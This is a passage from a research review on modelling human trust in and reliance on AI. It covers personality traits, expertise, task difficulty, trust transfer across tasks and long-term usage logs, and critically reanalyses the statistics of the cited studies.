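The trait score here is the person's distance from the average. If b isn't zero, the trait predicts someone's starting level of trust or reliance. If c isn't zero, it predicts how strongly they react to the AI's successes and failures. Most research on traits has measured trust only once, usually after the experiment, so it can't separate these two effects.

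### Twenty-eight traits and three types

In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang tracked the trust of 130 people, aged 23 on average, as they searched for threats at 100 simulated sites. At each site, participants had ten seconds to steer a drifting circle with a joystick and decide whether any of four drone photographs showed a person. They could see only one display at a time, so they lost points on the steering task by checking the photographs. An automatic detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" at the start of each search and was right 62% to 70% of the time, depending on the group. After each search, participants learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it.

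Before the experiment, everyone completed a survey of 28 traits, including personality, mood, reasoning and attitudes towards machines. Chung and Yang then fitted the personalised Beta model and sorted people by their average trust and the model's prediction error, as Guo and Yang had done. They found 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators. Disbelievers followed the detector without looking at the photographs on 18% of trials, compared with 42% for Bayesian decision makers and 40% for oscillators.

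Seven traits differed between the types:

| Trait | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting near-perfect automation (out of 5) | 1.88 | 1.55 | 2.14 | .008 |
| Expecting such systems to improve one's work (out of 7) | 5.73 | 5.24 | 6.07 | .01 |
| Positive mood (out of 5) | 2.80 | 2.75 | 3.37 | .019 |
| Masculinity, meaning belief in separate gender roles (out of 5) | 1.81 | 1.68 | 2.38 | .02 |
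| Intellect, meaning wide interests and imagination (out of 5) | 3.77 | 3.57 | 4.23 | .029 |
| Neuroticism (out of 5) | 2.67 | 3.09 | 2.61 | .046 |
| Extraversion (out of 5) | 2.99 | 2.74 | 3.54 | .05 |

If none of the 28 traits mattered, an average of 1.4 would still pass a test at the 5% level. Seven passed. If the tests were independent, chance would produce seven or more passes in fewer than one in 2,000 experiments. However, the traits overlap (cheerful people tend to be extraverted, for example), which makes it more likely that several pass together by chance. Some of the seven differences are probably real, but the results can't show which. None passes the stricter Bonferroni threshold of .0018, which is 5% divided by the number of tests.

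### What 70% accuracy means

Chung and Yang used the seven traits to build a decision tree that predicted a person's type with 70.0% accuracy. But 91 of the 130 participants (70%) were Bayesian decision makers, so predicting that type for everyone, without using the questionnaire, would have been just as accurate.

The test was also easier than it should have been. The researchers built the tree on a random 80% of participants and tested it on the other 20%, but they had already chosen the seven traits using everyone. Even a meaningless trait can separate the types by chance among these 130 people, and it will then tend to separate them among the test participants too. A fair test would choose the traits using only the training group. The tree could also have up to 64 end points for about 104 training participants, so it could fit the quirks of individuals. With only about 26 people in the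 test set, an accuracy of 70% is compatible with a true accuracy from 51% to 84%.

Chung and Yang defend the tree by pointing out that it identified 88% of disbelievers and 100% of oscillators, while always guessing the most common type would identify none. This is a reasonable defence, because predicting who is likely to distrust an assistant may be especially useful. But the tree was right only 70% of the time overall. If the test set had the same mix of types as the full sample, the tree must have correctly classified only about 60% of Bayesian decision makers, and about half of the people it classified as disbelievers or oscillators would have been Bayesian decision makers.

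The figures for the rarer types are also very uncertain. A test set of 26 would contain about five disbelievers and three oscillators, and identifying all three oscillators is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 44%.

These figures may not come from 26 people. Getting 18 of 26 predictions right would give 69.2% and 19 would give 73.1%, so 70.0% isn't possible. The percentages exactly fit the whole sample, as 22 of 25 disbelievers, 14 of 14 oscillators and 91 of 130 people overall. If they include the people used to build the tree, they are weak evidence of how well it would work on anyone new. A slightly larger test set could also explain them, for example with 7 of 8 disbelievers and 21 of 30 people overall.

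### Which traits recur

Bhat and colleagues had earlier compared eight traits across the same three types among the 45 people who searched houses with a drone. Yang worked on both studies, and the participants' average age was about 23 in each, so comparing them is a fairly weak test of whether the results generalise.

| Trait | Chung and Yang | Bhat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting near-perfect automation | p = .008 | p = .006 |
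| Extraversion | p = .05 | p = .011 |
| Intellect | p = .029 | p = .08 |
| Neuroticism | p = .046 | no difference reported |
| Agreeableness | no clear difference | p = .048 |
| General tendency to trust machines | p between .05 and .10 | p = .06 |
| Masculinity, positive mood, expected benefit to one's work | p from .01 to .02 | not measured |

Only extraversion and the expectation of near-perfect automation were significant at the 5% level in both studies. In each case, disbelievers had the lowest scores. Fisher's method, which combines p-values from separate experiments, gives combined p-values of about .0005 for high expectations and .005 for extraversion. Of the two, only high expectations would pass the Bonferroni threshold for 28 traits.

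High expectations are also the least surprising predictor, because someone who says they expect automation to be nearly perfect has more or less reported their initial trust.

### Do the types differ in how they learn?

A trait that predicts someone's type doesn't necessarily predict how they update, because neither average trust nor prediction error is a learning rate.

Chung and Yang also report the average parameters of the Beta model for each type. The last two columns of the table below show the trust these averages imply at the start and after 66 successes and 34 failures.

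| Type | Starting counts (success, failure) | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure | Starting trust | Trust after 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision maker | 232, 128 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Disbeliever | 72, 335 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Oscillator | 3.8, 3.5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Disbelievers gave failures 15 times as much weight as successes, but their starting counts were so high that this hardly affected their trust. With these averages, the gap in trust between disbelievers and Bayesian decision makers is 0.46 before the first trial and 0.51 after the last. Individuals may have changed much more than the averages suggest, especially the oscillators, whose ratings the model fitted badly. Still, a trait that separates disbelievers from Bayesian decision makers seems to predict mainly people's initial trust.

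The experiment with grammar, travel and picture tasks gives a cleaner comparison, because Biswas and colleagues related the same questionnaires to both opening beliefs and later updating. For each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation, a person's opening belief in the AI was 8.4 percentage points higher, or 7.3 after allowing for other traits. For each extra point on an AI literacy scale, it was 2.3 percentage points higher. People with a higher need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, started with slightly lower belief, but this could have been chance (p = .058). People who generally trusted automation also delegated more, while AI literacy and need for cognition had no reliable effect on delegation.

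*The Belief Update Gate* reports that none of the three traits predicted whose beliefs would stay the same. This null result contrasts with the clearly positive b for trust in automation, but it covers only one aspect of updating. Traits could still predict how far people's beliefs move when they do change.

### Cognitive style

People who think carefully might be expected to learn an AI's strengths faster. In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li, Lu and Yin studied cognitive style among 202 people who judged whether patients had diabetes, about three-quarters of them with some form of AI help. Their model assumes that a person gives a weight to each fact about the patient, such as blood glucose, and that the AI's advice changes these weights. When people see the AI's answer immediately, the rule is

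new weight = old weight ± AI's confidence × personal shift

with a plus if the AI predicts diabetes and a minus if it doesn't. Suppose someone gives blood glucose a weight of 2 and has a personal shift of 0.5. If the AI is 90% confident that the patient has diabetes, the weight rises to 2.45, and if it is 90% confident of the opposite, the weight falls to 1.55. The size of the shifts measures how much the AI influences that person.

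Li, Lu and Yin measured cognitive style with three trick questions whose obvious answers are wrong. They called people who got all three right reflective and people who got none right intuitive. When people saw the AI's advice immediately, it influenced reflective people more than the others. When people answered before seeing the advice, it influenced reflective people more if it agreed with them, but there was no detectable difference between the groups if it contradicted them. Disagreement matters more for reliance, because only then can people switch to the AI's answer. Another group saw which facts were important to the AI's answer, but not the answer itself. These explanations influenced intuitive people more than those who got one or two questions right.

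Li, Lu and Yin suggest that reflective people may have sensed how good the AI was, since it was right 87% of the time. But participants got no feedback on its performance, and the model treats every decision separately, so the study can't show whether reflective people learned faster. The comparisons are also small, because the 50 or so people given each form of assistance were divided into three styles. In the threat-detector experiment, scores on a seven-question reasoning test of the same kind did not clearly differ between the three types of people.

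### AI literacy and agreeableness

A trait can affect trust and reliance in opposite directions. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to decide on a budget for flood defences in a fictional city. Participants read experts' advice to set aside money for the project's risks, and then approved or rejected the budget. Next they talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% switched to rejecting it, depending on the assistant's style. The researchers counted this switch as reliance on the AI.

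People who rated themselves as more familiar with AI trusted the assistant's competence less (a standardised coefficient of −0.14) but were more likely to follow its argument (0.18). More agreeable people trusted it more (0.14) but were less likely to follow it (−0.14), perhaps because they preferred to side with the experts. A model that used familiarity with AI only to set a person's trust, and then predicted reliance from trust, would wrongly predict that people more familiar with AI rely on it less.

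The experiment measured how much one conversation changed one decision. That decision had no right answer, so participants never learned whether the assistant was right. The experiment therefore does not show how AI literacy or agreeableness affects learning from the AI's record. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that the literacy scores may partly reflect confidence. They cite research using objective tests, which found that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it.

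The same researchers found a different pattern when people answered factual questions. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants could check its answers however they liked, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Self-rated chatbot literacy did not predict whether people agreed with the chatbot or checked its answers. But when the chatbot was wrong, the odds of finding the right answer rose by about half for each standard deviation of literacy.

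General trust in chatbots was a better predictor of reliance. People with more trust agreed with the chatbot more and checked other websites much less, whereas Pyae's survey found almost no link between trust and checking. The results may differ because this study recorded what people did, while Pyae's asked them. However, participants reported their trust only after the six questions, so those who had caught the chatbot making mistakes may have lowered their ratings.

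People in this experiment also had consistent checking habits. Eighty-two visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Yazan and colleagues' estimates imply that, after accounting for trust, literacy and several other influences, about 90% of the remaining variation in the underlying tendency to check came from differences between people. The tendency did not change detectably over the six questions. A modeller would probably learn more about someone's checking habits by observing whether they check the first answer or two than by asking about their traits.

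AI literacy may affect how people respond to warnings. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, messages about the risks of AI brought the trust of people with low AI literacy closer to that of people with high literacy. This is an effect on how trust changes, but after a message rather than through experience with the AI. Three of the ten tests of this kind were significant, compared with an average of 0.5 expected by chance.

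### What traits add to a model

There is a fairly good case for using traits to set a starting value. In the multi-task experiment, two people two points apart on the scale of trust in automation would start about 17 percentage points apart in their belief about the AI. How long this helps a model depends on the update rule. If both people follow exponential smoothing with a = 0.8 and see the same ten outcomes, the gap shrinks to less than 2 percentage points. Under a Beta-count rule with equal weights and starting counts that add up to nine, a gap of 8 percentage points remains. If neither person ever changes their belief, the full gap remains and the questionnaire stays as useful as it was at the start.

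There is much less evidence for using traits to set a learning rate, but a link would have been hard to detect in existing studies. Estimated learning rates are noisy, which weakens their correlation with traits. If a trait had a correlation of 0.3 with people's true learning rates, and the estimated rates had a correlation of 0.5 with the true ones, the trait's correlation with the estimates would be only about 0.15. Researchers would need around 350 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. The three experiments that tracked trust or belief trial by trial and also measured traits had 45, 130 and 240 participants. A modeller can reasonably use a person's general trust in automation to set the starting value, but should keep the learning rate at the group's average until that person's behaviour justifies changing it.

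## Expertise and type of task

Expertise and the type of task seem to be more promising predictors than personality or attitudes, because they affect both how much a person could gain from an AI and how well they can judge its answers.

### Three kinds of expertise

Expertise can mean skill at the task, confidence in that skill, or knowledge of AI. A model with a single coefficient for "expertise" would treat people who differ in these ways alike. Suppose an assistant books 90% of refunds correctly. A bookkeeper who gets 97% right alone has good reason to overrule it when they disagree. A colleague who gets only 80% right but believes the figure is 97% will overrule it just as often, and will usually be wrong to do so. A third bookkeeper is no better at the work but knows that the assistant tends to confuse refunds with expenses, so they check the refunds and accept the rest.

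*Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), an interview study of people who use a bird-identification app, similarly distinguishes between knowing the subject, being able to assess the AI's answers, and knowing how to operate the AI. One user thought the app suited their current knowledge of birds, but expected to be comfortable with a more expert source once they knew more. Reliance on the app could therefore fall as the user's skill grows, even if the app never makes a mistake.

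### Does experience predict who gains from AI?

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, provide unusually detailed evidence on individual professionals. In their study, 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Most read 30 cases with an AI's predictions and 30 others without, while 33 read the same 60 cases both ways. The researchers measured each radiologist's error as the gap, in percentage points, between the radiologist's estimate and the correct probability, and the AI's effect as the reduction in that error.

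The effect of AI on the radiologists ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4, while their errors without AI ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points. After partial pooling, the half who benefited most gained 0.47 points on average and the other half lost 0.36. Sorting people by their own results always produces some gap, but partial pooling would have removed most of it if the differences had been only noise.

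Experience did not predict who would gain. Yu and colleagues combined years of practice, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools in one regression. The radiologists it predicted would benefit more gained 0.07 points, and the others gained 0.09. Given the uncertainty in these figures, the true difference could still be about 0.4, roughly half the gap between the two halves above, so experience could matter somewhat.

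Skill did not reliably predict the gain either. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and the AI's effect on another. Using the same cases for both can make less skilled radiologists appear to benefit more, purely by chance. For example, if every radiologist's true error were 10 points with or without the AI, one who was unlucky on the cases without AI might have an error of 12 and then 10 with it, an apparent gain of 2. One who was lucky might go from 8 to 10, an apparent loss. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases for both measurements, each extra point of unassisted error appeared to bring 0.36 points of benefit.

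The AI's accuracy mattered much more. When its prediction was within 20 points of the truth, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 17 points, though this happened in only 371 readings. The radiologists evidently could not always tell when the AI was badly wrong.

These results measure how much radiologists benefited from the AI, not how much they relied on it. A radiologist who ignores the AI gains nothing, but so does one who always follows it and loses as much when it is wrong as they gain when it is right. Yu and colleagues also couldn't check whether anyone's use of the AI improved with practice, because of how the experiment randomised its conditions.

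Results from other medical studies differ on who benefits. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, from 2024, readers with little experience improved most, but the total rose only from 181 to 188 correct diagnoses out of 240, which could be chance. Everyone did the unassisted session first, so familiarity could explain part of the rise. A 2025 lung cancer study, *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, found a clear gain for a radiologist with 26 years of experience but none for one with 15 years, who had done better than the first without the model. The study suggests that the second radiologist had less room to improve, but with only two people, the difference could also be due to luck on the unassisted cases.

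Two meta-analyses from 2026 do not settle whether the benefit of AI depends on a doctor's experience. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* reports no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists. In *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, junior doctors using AI performed worse than senior doctors using AI once the analysis adjusted for the type of scan. But this comparison does not measure how much AI helped each group. Yu and colleagues found that radiologists who did better alone also did better with AI, which would produce the same result even if everyone gained equally.

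Direct evidence on experts' reliance is scarcer still, because nearly all the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

### Knowledge of AI

As people learn more about AI, they could rely on it more at first and then less. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this idea on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1, based on a short quiz, how much they had heard about AI, and their experience with AI and programming.

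With other influences held constant, their equation for switching after AI advice was

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289·b − 1.547·b²

where b is the AI background score. The predicted chance of switching rises from 20% at the lowest score to a peak of 25% and then falls to 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it.

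The fall is less certain than the rise. The equation gives 16% at a score of 1, but the highest score in the sample was 0.86, where it gives about 19%. Relatively few participants provide evidence about the fall, because it starts after a score of 0.42 and three-quarters of them scored below about 0.31. A linear term could still miss the pattern entirely, since a straight line from 20% at one end to 19% at the other is almost flat.

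The curve also counts good and bad switches together. Among people who had done poorly in the practice rounds, those with more AI background used the advice better. The share of their switches that corrected a mistake, instead of introducing one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. A model that predicted only how often people switch would not capture this improvement.

Horowitz and Kahn used accuracy in five practice rounds as their measure of self-confidence. People who got none right switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people who got all five right. But practice accuracy also reflects skill, so this difference doesn't show whether people kept their answers because they were good at the task or because they felt confident. Asking people how many they expected to get right would help separate confidence from skill.

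Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age who had attended university. When the AI was wrong on the easier rounds, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public.

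The cadets had more AI background and were right in 77% of practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. In a regression, neither difference explained the gap, but the regression assumed that AI background had a linear effect, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier study. The cadets' military training may have helped, but the gap could also be because the public sample came from nine countries and took part three years earlier.

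Kahn and colleagues report that the two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 45% of trials for the public and 44% for the cadets. This comparison is hard to interpret because people who were right from the start and kept their answer may have been counted as rejecting the AI. The 1,592 trials for the public are about as many as all of their easier rounds with AI advice, which would include rounds where the person and the AI already agreed.

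The cadets also responded more than the public to what they were told about their adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing, while the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. Expertise may therefore affect which evidence people respond to as well as how strongly they respond.

### How trust moves from one task to another

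In the experiment with grammar, travel and picture tasks, Biswas and colleagues found that people carried over part of their belief in the AI from one task to the next. A model of people's reliance on a general-purpose assistant needs a rule for how much of this belief carries over between any two tasks.

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), Soh, Xie and colleagues developed such rules from an experiment with 32 people. Participants watched a household robot that fetched objects and moved around a room, and a simulated car that parked and drove through traffic. In each setting, they sorted 12 tasks by type and difficulty and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the machine to do three of them. They then watched it succeed twice or fail twice at other tasks, and rated the three again.

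Trust transferred mostly between tasks of the same type. After the household demonstrations, people's trust in the task they had watched differed from their trust in another task by an average of 0.28 points if the two tasks were of the same type and 1.78 points if they were not. Trust gained from successes also transferred more to easier tasks than to harder ones. After successes in the driving simulation, the gap in trust between the two tasks was 1.25 points when the new task was easier and 2.43 points when it was harder.

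Soh and colleagues' first model uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating a whole function from a few observations. Here the function gives a trust score for every task, and the method assumes that scores for similar tasks change together. The model converts the words that describe each task into numbers and uses them to place the task on a three-dimensional map, which it learns from the trust ratings. The similarity of two tasks depends on their distance d on the map:

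similarity = exp(−d²)

Suppose someone sees the robot pick up a can, and their trust score for that task rises by 1. If picking up a bottle is 0.5 away on the map, the similarity is 0.78, so the score for the bottle rises by 0.78. If moving to the door is 1.5 away, its score rises by only 0.11. Another equation converts the scores into trust between 0 and 1.

The similarity between two tasks is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself explain why success transfers better to easier tasks. One version of the model therefore gives tasks different starting scores. Suppose an easy task starts at 0.5 and a hard one at −0.5, their similarity is 0.8, and a success adds 1 to the score of the task observed. Success on the hard task then raises the easy task's score to 1.3, while success on the easy task raises the hard task's score to 0.3. Both increases are 0.8, but people still trust the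 machine less with the hard task because its score started lower.

The second model is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of past observations as a list of numbers. It makes no assumption that people follow Bayes' rule, and learns from the data how each outcome should change the memory:

new memory = (1 − v)·old memory + v·proposed memory

This resembles exponential smoothing with v as the learning rate, except that the network recalculates v from the task, the outcome and its current memory. It also learns a numerical description of each task. To predict trust in a task, it takes the dot product of the memory and the description and converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. A third, hybrid model starts with the Gaussian process and adds a small neural network to correct its updates.

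Soh and colleagues tested the models on people they had left out of the training data, and separately on tasks they had left out. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.16 is about one point on the original rating scale.

| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New tasks, household | New tasks, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust never changes | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |
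| One trust value, linear rule | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Gaussian process, similarity only | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| Gaussian process with starting scores | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Recurrent network | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |

On new tasks, the hybrid's error was 20% lower than the linear rule's in the household setting and 27% lower in driving. Much of this improvement seems to come from information about which tasks people distrust at the start. For new people in the driving setting, similarity alone gave no improvement over the linear rule, while adding starting scores reduced the error by 15%. The test included ratings that people gave before any demonstration, so a model could do well by predicting initial trust without predicting how it changes.

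Each participant saw only two demonstrations per setting, both with the same outcome, so the experiment can't show whether the models would track trust over a long series of successes and failures. Word descriptions are also a crude guide to how similar tasks are. After one simulated person saw the robot avoid obstacles but fail to pick up a lemon, the model sensibly predicted more trust in the robot going to the table (0.86) than in it picking up a banana (0.61), but it also predicted trust of 0.83 in the robot's ability to navigate to the moon.

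### What people infer from a single answer

People who use a chatbot have to generalise across far more tasks than people who use a robot. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers then focused on pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates, and collected 18,972 responses across 79 kinds of task. A language-processing model could predict from the text of the questions which pairs would change people's estimates, which suggests that people generalise in fairly consistent ways.

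Those generalisations can make a better AI less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one AI that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user gives the first AI 30 arithmetic questions and it answers them all correctly. The user then sees the second AI solve a multivariable problem, concludes that it can do any mathematics, and gives it ten questions of each kind. The second AI answers only 20 of the 30 correctly, although it is at least as good as the first on every question.

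Many estimates in that survey did not change, whereas *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. The two findings may be compatible, since people can believe that abilities go together and still consider one answer too little evidence to change a specific estimate.

People also seem to judge AI by human standards. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, report that people infer too much from an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy and its successes on tasks that humans find hard. This distorted people's beliefs in laboratory experiments, and a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice had consistent results. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that people's predictions of an AI's choices were closer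 to human choices than to the AI's actual choices.

Such beliefs do not always affect reliance. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors. The errors were in either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on further diagrams and earned 50 cents for each success.

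The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants cared only about expected winnings, those bids imply that they saw a 54% chance of success after watching the AI succeed nine times in ten, and a 42% chance after watching it succeed five times. A 40-point drop in the AI's success rate lowered the implied chance by only 12 points. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, and doubts about doing so may partly explain the low bids after a good record.

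People bid 23 cents on average after seeing errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after seeing errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The type of error did, however, make a small difference to their answers on a questionnaire about AI's usefulness. Among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, five easy errors also lowered bids more than five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that an odd pattern of errors may not put people off if it is easy to recognise, as it was here.

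### Stakes, difficulty and time pressure

Higher stakes should make people more selective about when they use an AI. If a right answer gains G and a wrong one loses L, using the AI pays only when its chance of being right is above

L / (G + L)

The threshold for using an AI is 50% when the gain and loss are equal, and 90% when the loss is nine times the gain. Overconfidence also does more harm when the loss is larger. Suppose someone believes an AI is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 80%. They would use it in both cases, but with a gain of 1 per right answer, they would gain an average of 0.6 per question at the lower stakes and lose an average of 1 at the higher. Vafa and colleagues found a similar reversal. Larger language models suited people's expectations better when the stakes were low, but at high stakes some larger models did worse on the questions people chose for them,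 because people were overconfident after a few interactions.

The effects of difficulty and time pressure are hard to separate. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched to the AI's answer about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, and they always came last. Some hid a feature people needed to identify the aircraft, so following the AI was often reasonable. In *Guided By AI* (2024), people trusted an AI slightly less after difficult tasks than after easy ones, but the AI was also less accurate on the difficult tasks.

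Pressure does not always make people rely more on machines. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

People can also rely too much on AI for easy tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compares easy and difficult versions of everyday tasks, such as naming one Olympic medallist or five, and reports that people overestimate the benefits of AI on the easy ones.

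### Why one term for difficulty fails

A single fixed coefficient for difficulty fails when difficulty affects experts and novices differently. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of easy expense claims and 75% of hard ones, and people know this as well as their own accuracy. Their chance of relying on the AI depends on its advantage over them:

log-odds of relying = 10 × (AI's accuracy − own accuracy)

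| | Own accuracy | AI's advantage | Chance of relying | Prediction with one difficulty term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, easy claim | 98% | −3 points | 43% | 29% |
| Expert, hard claim | 90% | −15 points | 18% | 32% |
| Novice, easy claim | 90% | +5 points | 62% | 76% |
| Novice, hard claim | 50% | +25 points | 92% | 79% |

Difficulty lowers the expert's reliance by 24 percentage points and raises the novice's by 30. The last column shows the predictions of a linear model with one term for expertise and one for difficulty, fitted to equal numbers of experts and novices. In this model, difficulty raises everyone's reliance by 3 points, and the prediction in every row is wrong by about 14 points.

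The estimate also depends on the ratio of experts to novices. With three experts for every novice, the estimated effect of difficulty in the same model would be an 11-point drop in reliance. Two studies could therefore report opposite effects of difficulty even if all participants followed the same rule.

Adding a term that multiplies expertise by difficulty would fix this example. A more general solution is to model the person's accuracy and the AI's accuracy separately. The item-response model in the earlier section on individual models already does this for people. The combined model then needs separate difficulty values for the person and the AI, since a task can be hard for a person and easy for an AI. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Perception of Difficulty*, note that researchers usually estimate these two difficulties independently and have not adequately examined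 how they differ.

### What a model would have to measure

Several of these quantities are available before a person has used the AI at all.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Known before use? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at the task | Test cases without AI | Yes |
| Confidence in that skill | Ask for expected accuracy on the same cases | Yes |
| Knowledge of AI | Quiz and questions about past use | Yes |
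| Difficulty for people | Share of similar people who get the task wrong | Yes, for standard tasks |
| Difficulty for the AI | The AI's error rate on cases with known answers | Partly, as it can change with each new version |
| Stakes and time available | Cost of a mistake, cost of checking, deadline | Often |
| How the person groups tasks | Similarity ratings, or task descriptions | Roughly |
| Ability to spot the AI's mistakes | Choices after right and wrong advice | No |
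| Carry-over of trust between tasks | Repeated choices across tasks | No |

Job titles and years of service are poor substitutes for measuring what is in the first two rows, at least among the radiologists. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring how each radiologist responds to the AI on realistic cases before deciding whether to give it to them. The same trial could also measure how well each person spots the AI's mistakes, provided it includes enough wrong advice. An AI that is right 95% of the time would make about three mistakes in 60 cases, far too few to estimate one person's ability to spot them.

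A modeller's prior information about a user should also count for less as evidence builds up. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a theoretical paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, proposes that people's background and general beliefs shape their first impression of an AI, and that general beliefs matter less once they know more about the system itself. In a multi-task model, this would happen separately for each type of task. A bookkeeper who has seen the assistant handle train tickets for six months may still rely on first impressions when it handles its first foreign invoice. Measurements of users' AI knowledge and task skill can also go out of date, because knowledge of AI grows with use and skill at the task may decline if the AI does most of the work.

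## Usage logs and field trials over months

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or two, which is too short to show how reliance changes over months of ordinary use. Usage logs cover those months, but people start and stop using the AI during that time, and the logs rarely record whether its answers were right.

### Individual users and the average user

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied logs from Microsoft's chatbot Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They left out everyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that they could follow people from roughly their first conversation. They sampled about 250 people for each number of active days, from 1 up to 50 or more, for a total of 11,905 users. For comparison, they also sampled about 1,000 conversations from each day, regardless of who wrote them.

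The daily samples changed much more over the six months than individual users did. In the samples, simple look-ups fell from 62% to 49% of conversations, requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%, and the number of messages per conversation rose by about half. Between the first and last quarter of a person's active days, their sentences became 6% to 10% longer, and the share of tasks they completed rose by 2% at most. The corresponding changes in the daily samples were about three times as large, and the differences between frequent and infrequent users were about ten times as large. People active on 11 to 25 days sent fewer messages per conversation over time, the opposite of the overall trend.

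Hicke and Tomlinson attribute the difference to newcomers. Among people who were active for only one to four days, and so had little time to change, those who arrived later in the year already behaved like the later population.

The same thing could happen with reliance. Suppose 100 bookkeepers start using an assistant in April, and another 100 join in September.

| | Entries let through unchecked, April | Entries let through unchecked, September | Change |
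|---|---|---|---|
| 100 original users | 40% | 42% | +2 points |
| 100 newcomers | – | 50% | – |
| Everyone | 40% | 46% | +6 points |

The average rises three times as much as any individual's reliance. If the assistant is always right, the original users have closed about 3% of the gap between 40% and full reliance, but the average has closed 10% of it. A modeller who fitted exponential smoothing to the average would therefore think people learn three times as fast as they do. If the newcomers let through only 30% of entries, the average would fall to 36%, even though every original user had come to rely on the assistant more. This differs from the averaging error in the laboratory belief data, because that group contained the same people throughout.

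In the Copilot data, everyone in the sample on 1 April was new, but by September many were returning users. Frequent users had written longer sentences from the start, so average sentence length would have risen as occasional users dropped out, even if later newcomers had been like earlier ones. The check on people active for one to four days suggests that newcomers did differ, but it does not show how much of the trend came from that difference and how much from occasional users leaving.

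A partial remedy is to give each user their own starting level in a regression. *Evolving with AI* (2026) does this with two years of records from programmers' devices, comparing those who used AI with those who didn't. The separate starting levels account for lasting differences between users, but the model still assumes that everyone in a group changes at the same rate.

The small changes within users in the Copilot study are averages, and Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that people could have changed in different directions, with their changes cancelling out. Their measure of completed tasks is also weak, since two human raters agreed on only 62% of the conversations they checked. The clearest change within users was that they tried 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and topic in the last quarter of their active days than in the first.

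### Habits from the first few sessions

People's wording settles even faster than their choice of tasks. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed 139,535 conversations by 7,955 people in WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. They separated the task in each opening message from the wording around it, such as "please" or "can you help me", and counted how many distinct kinds of each a person had used after *n* conversations. For 2,032 regular users, the averages closely followed two curves:

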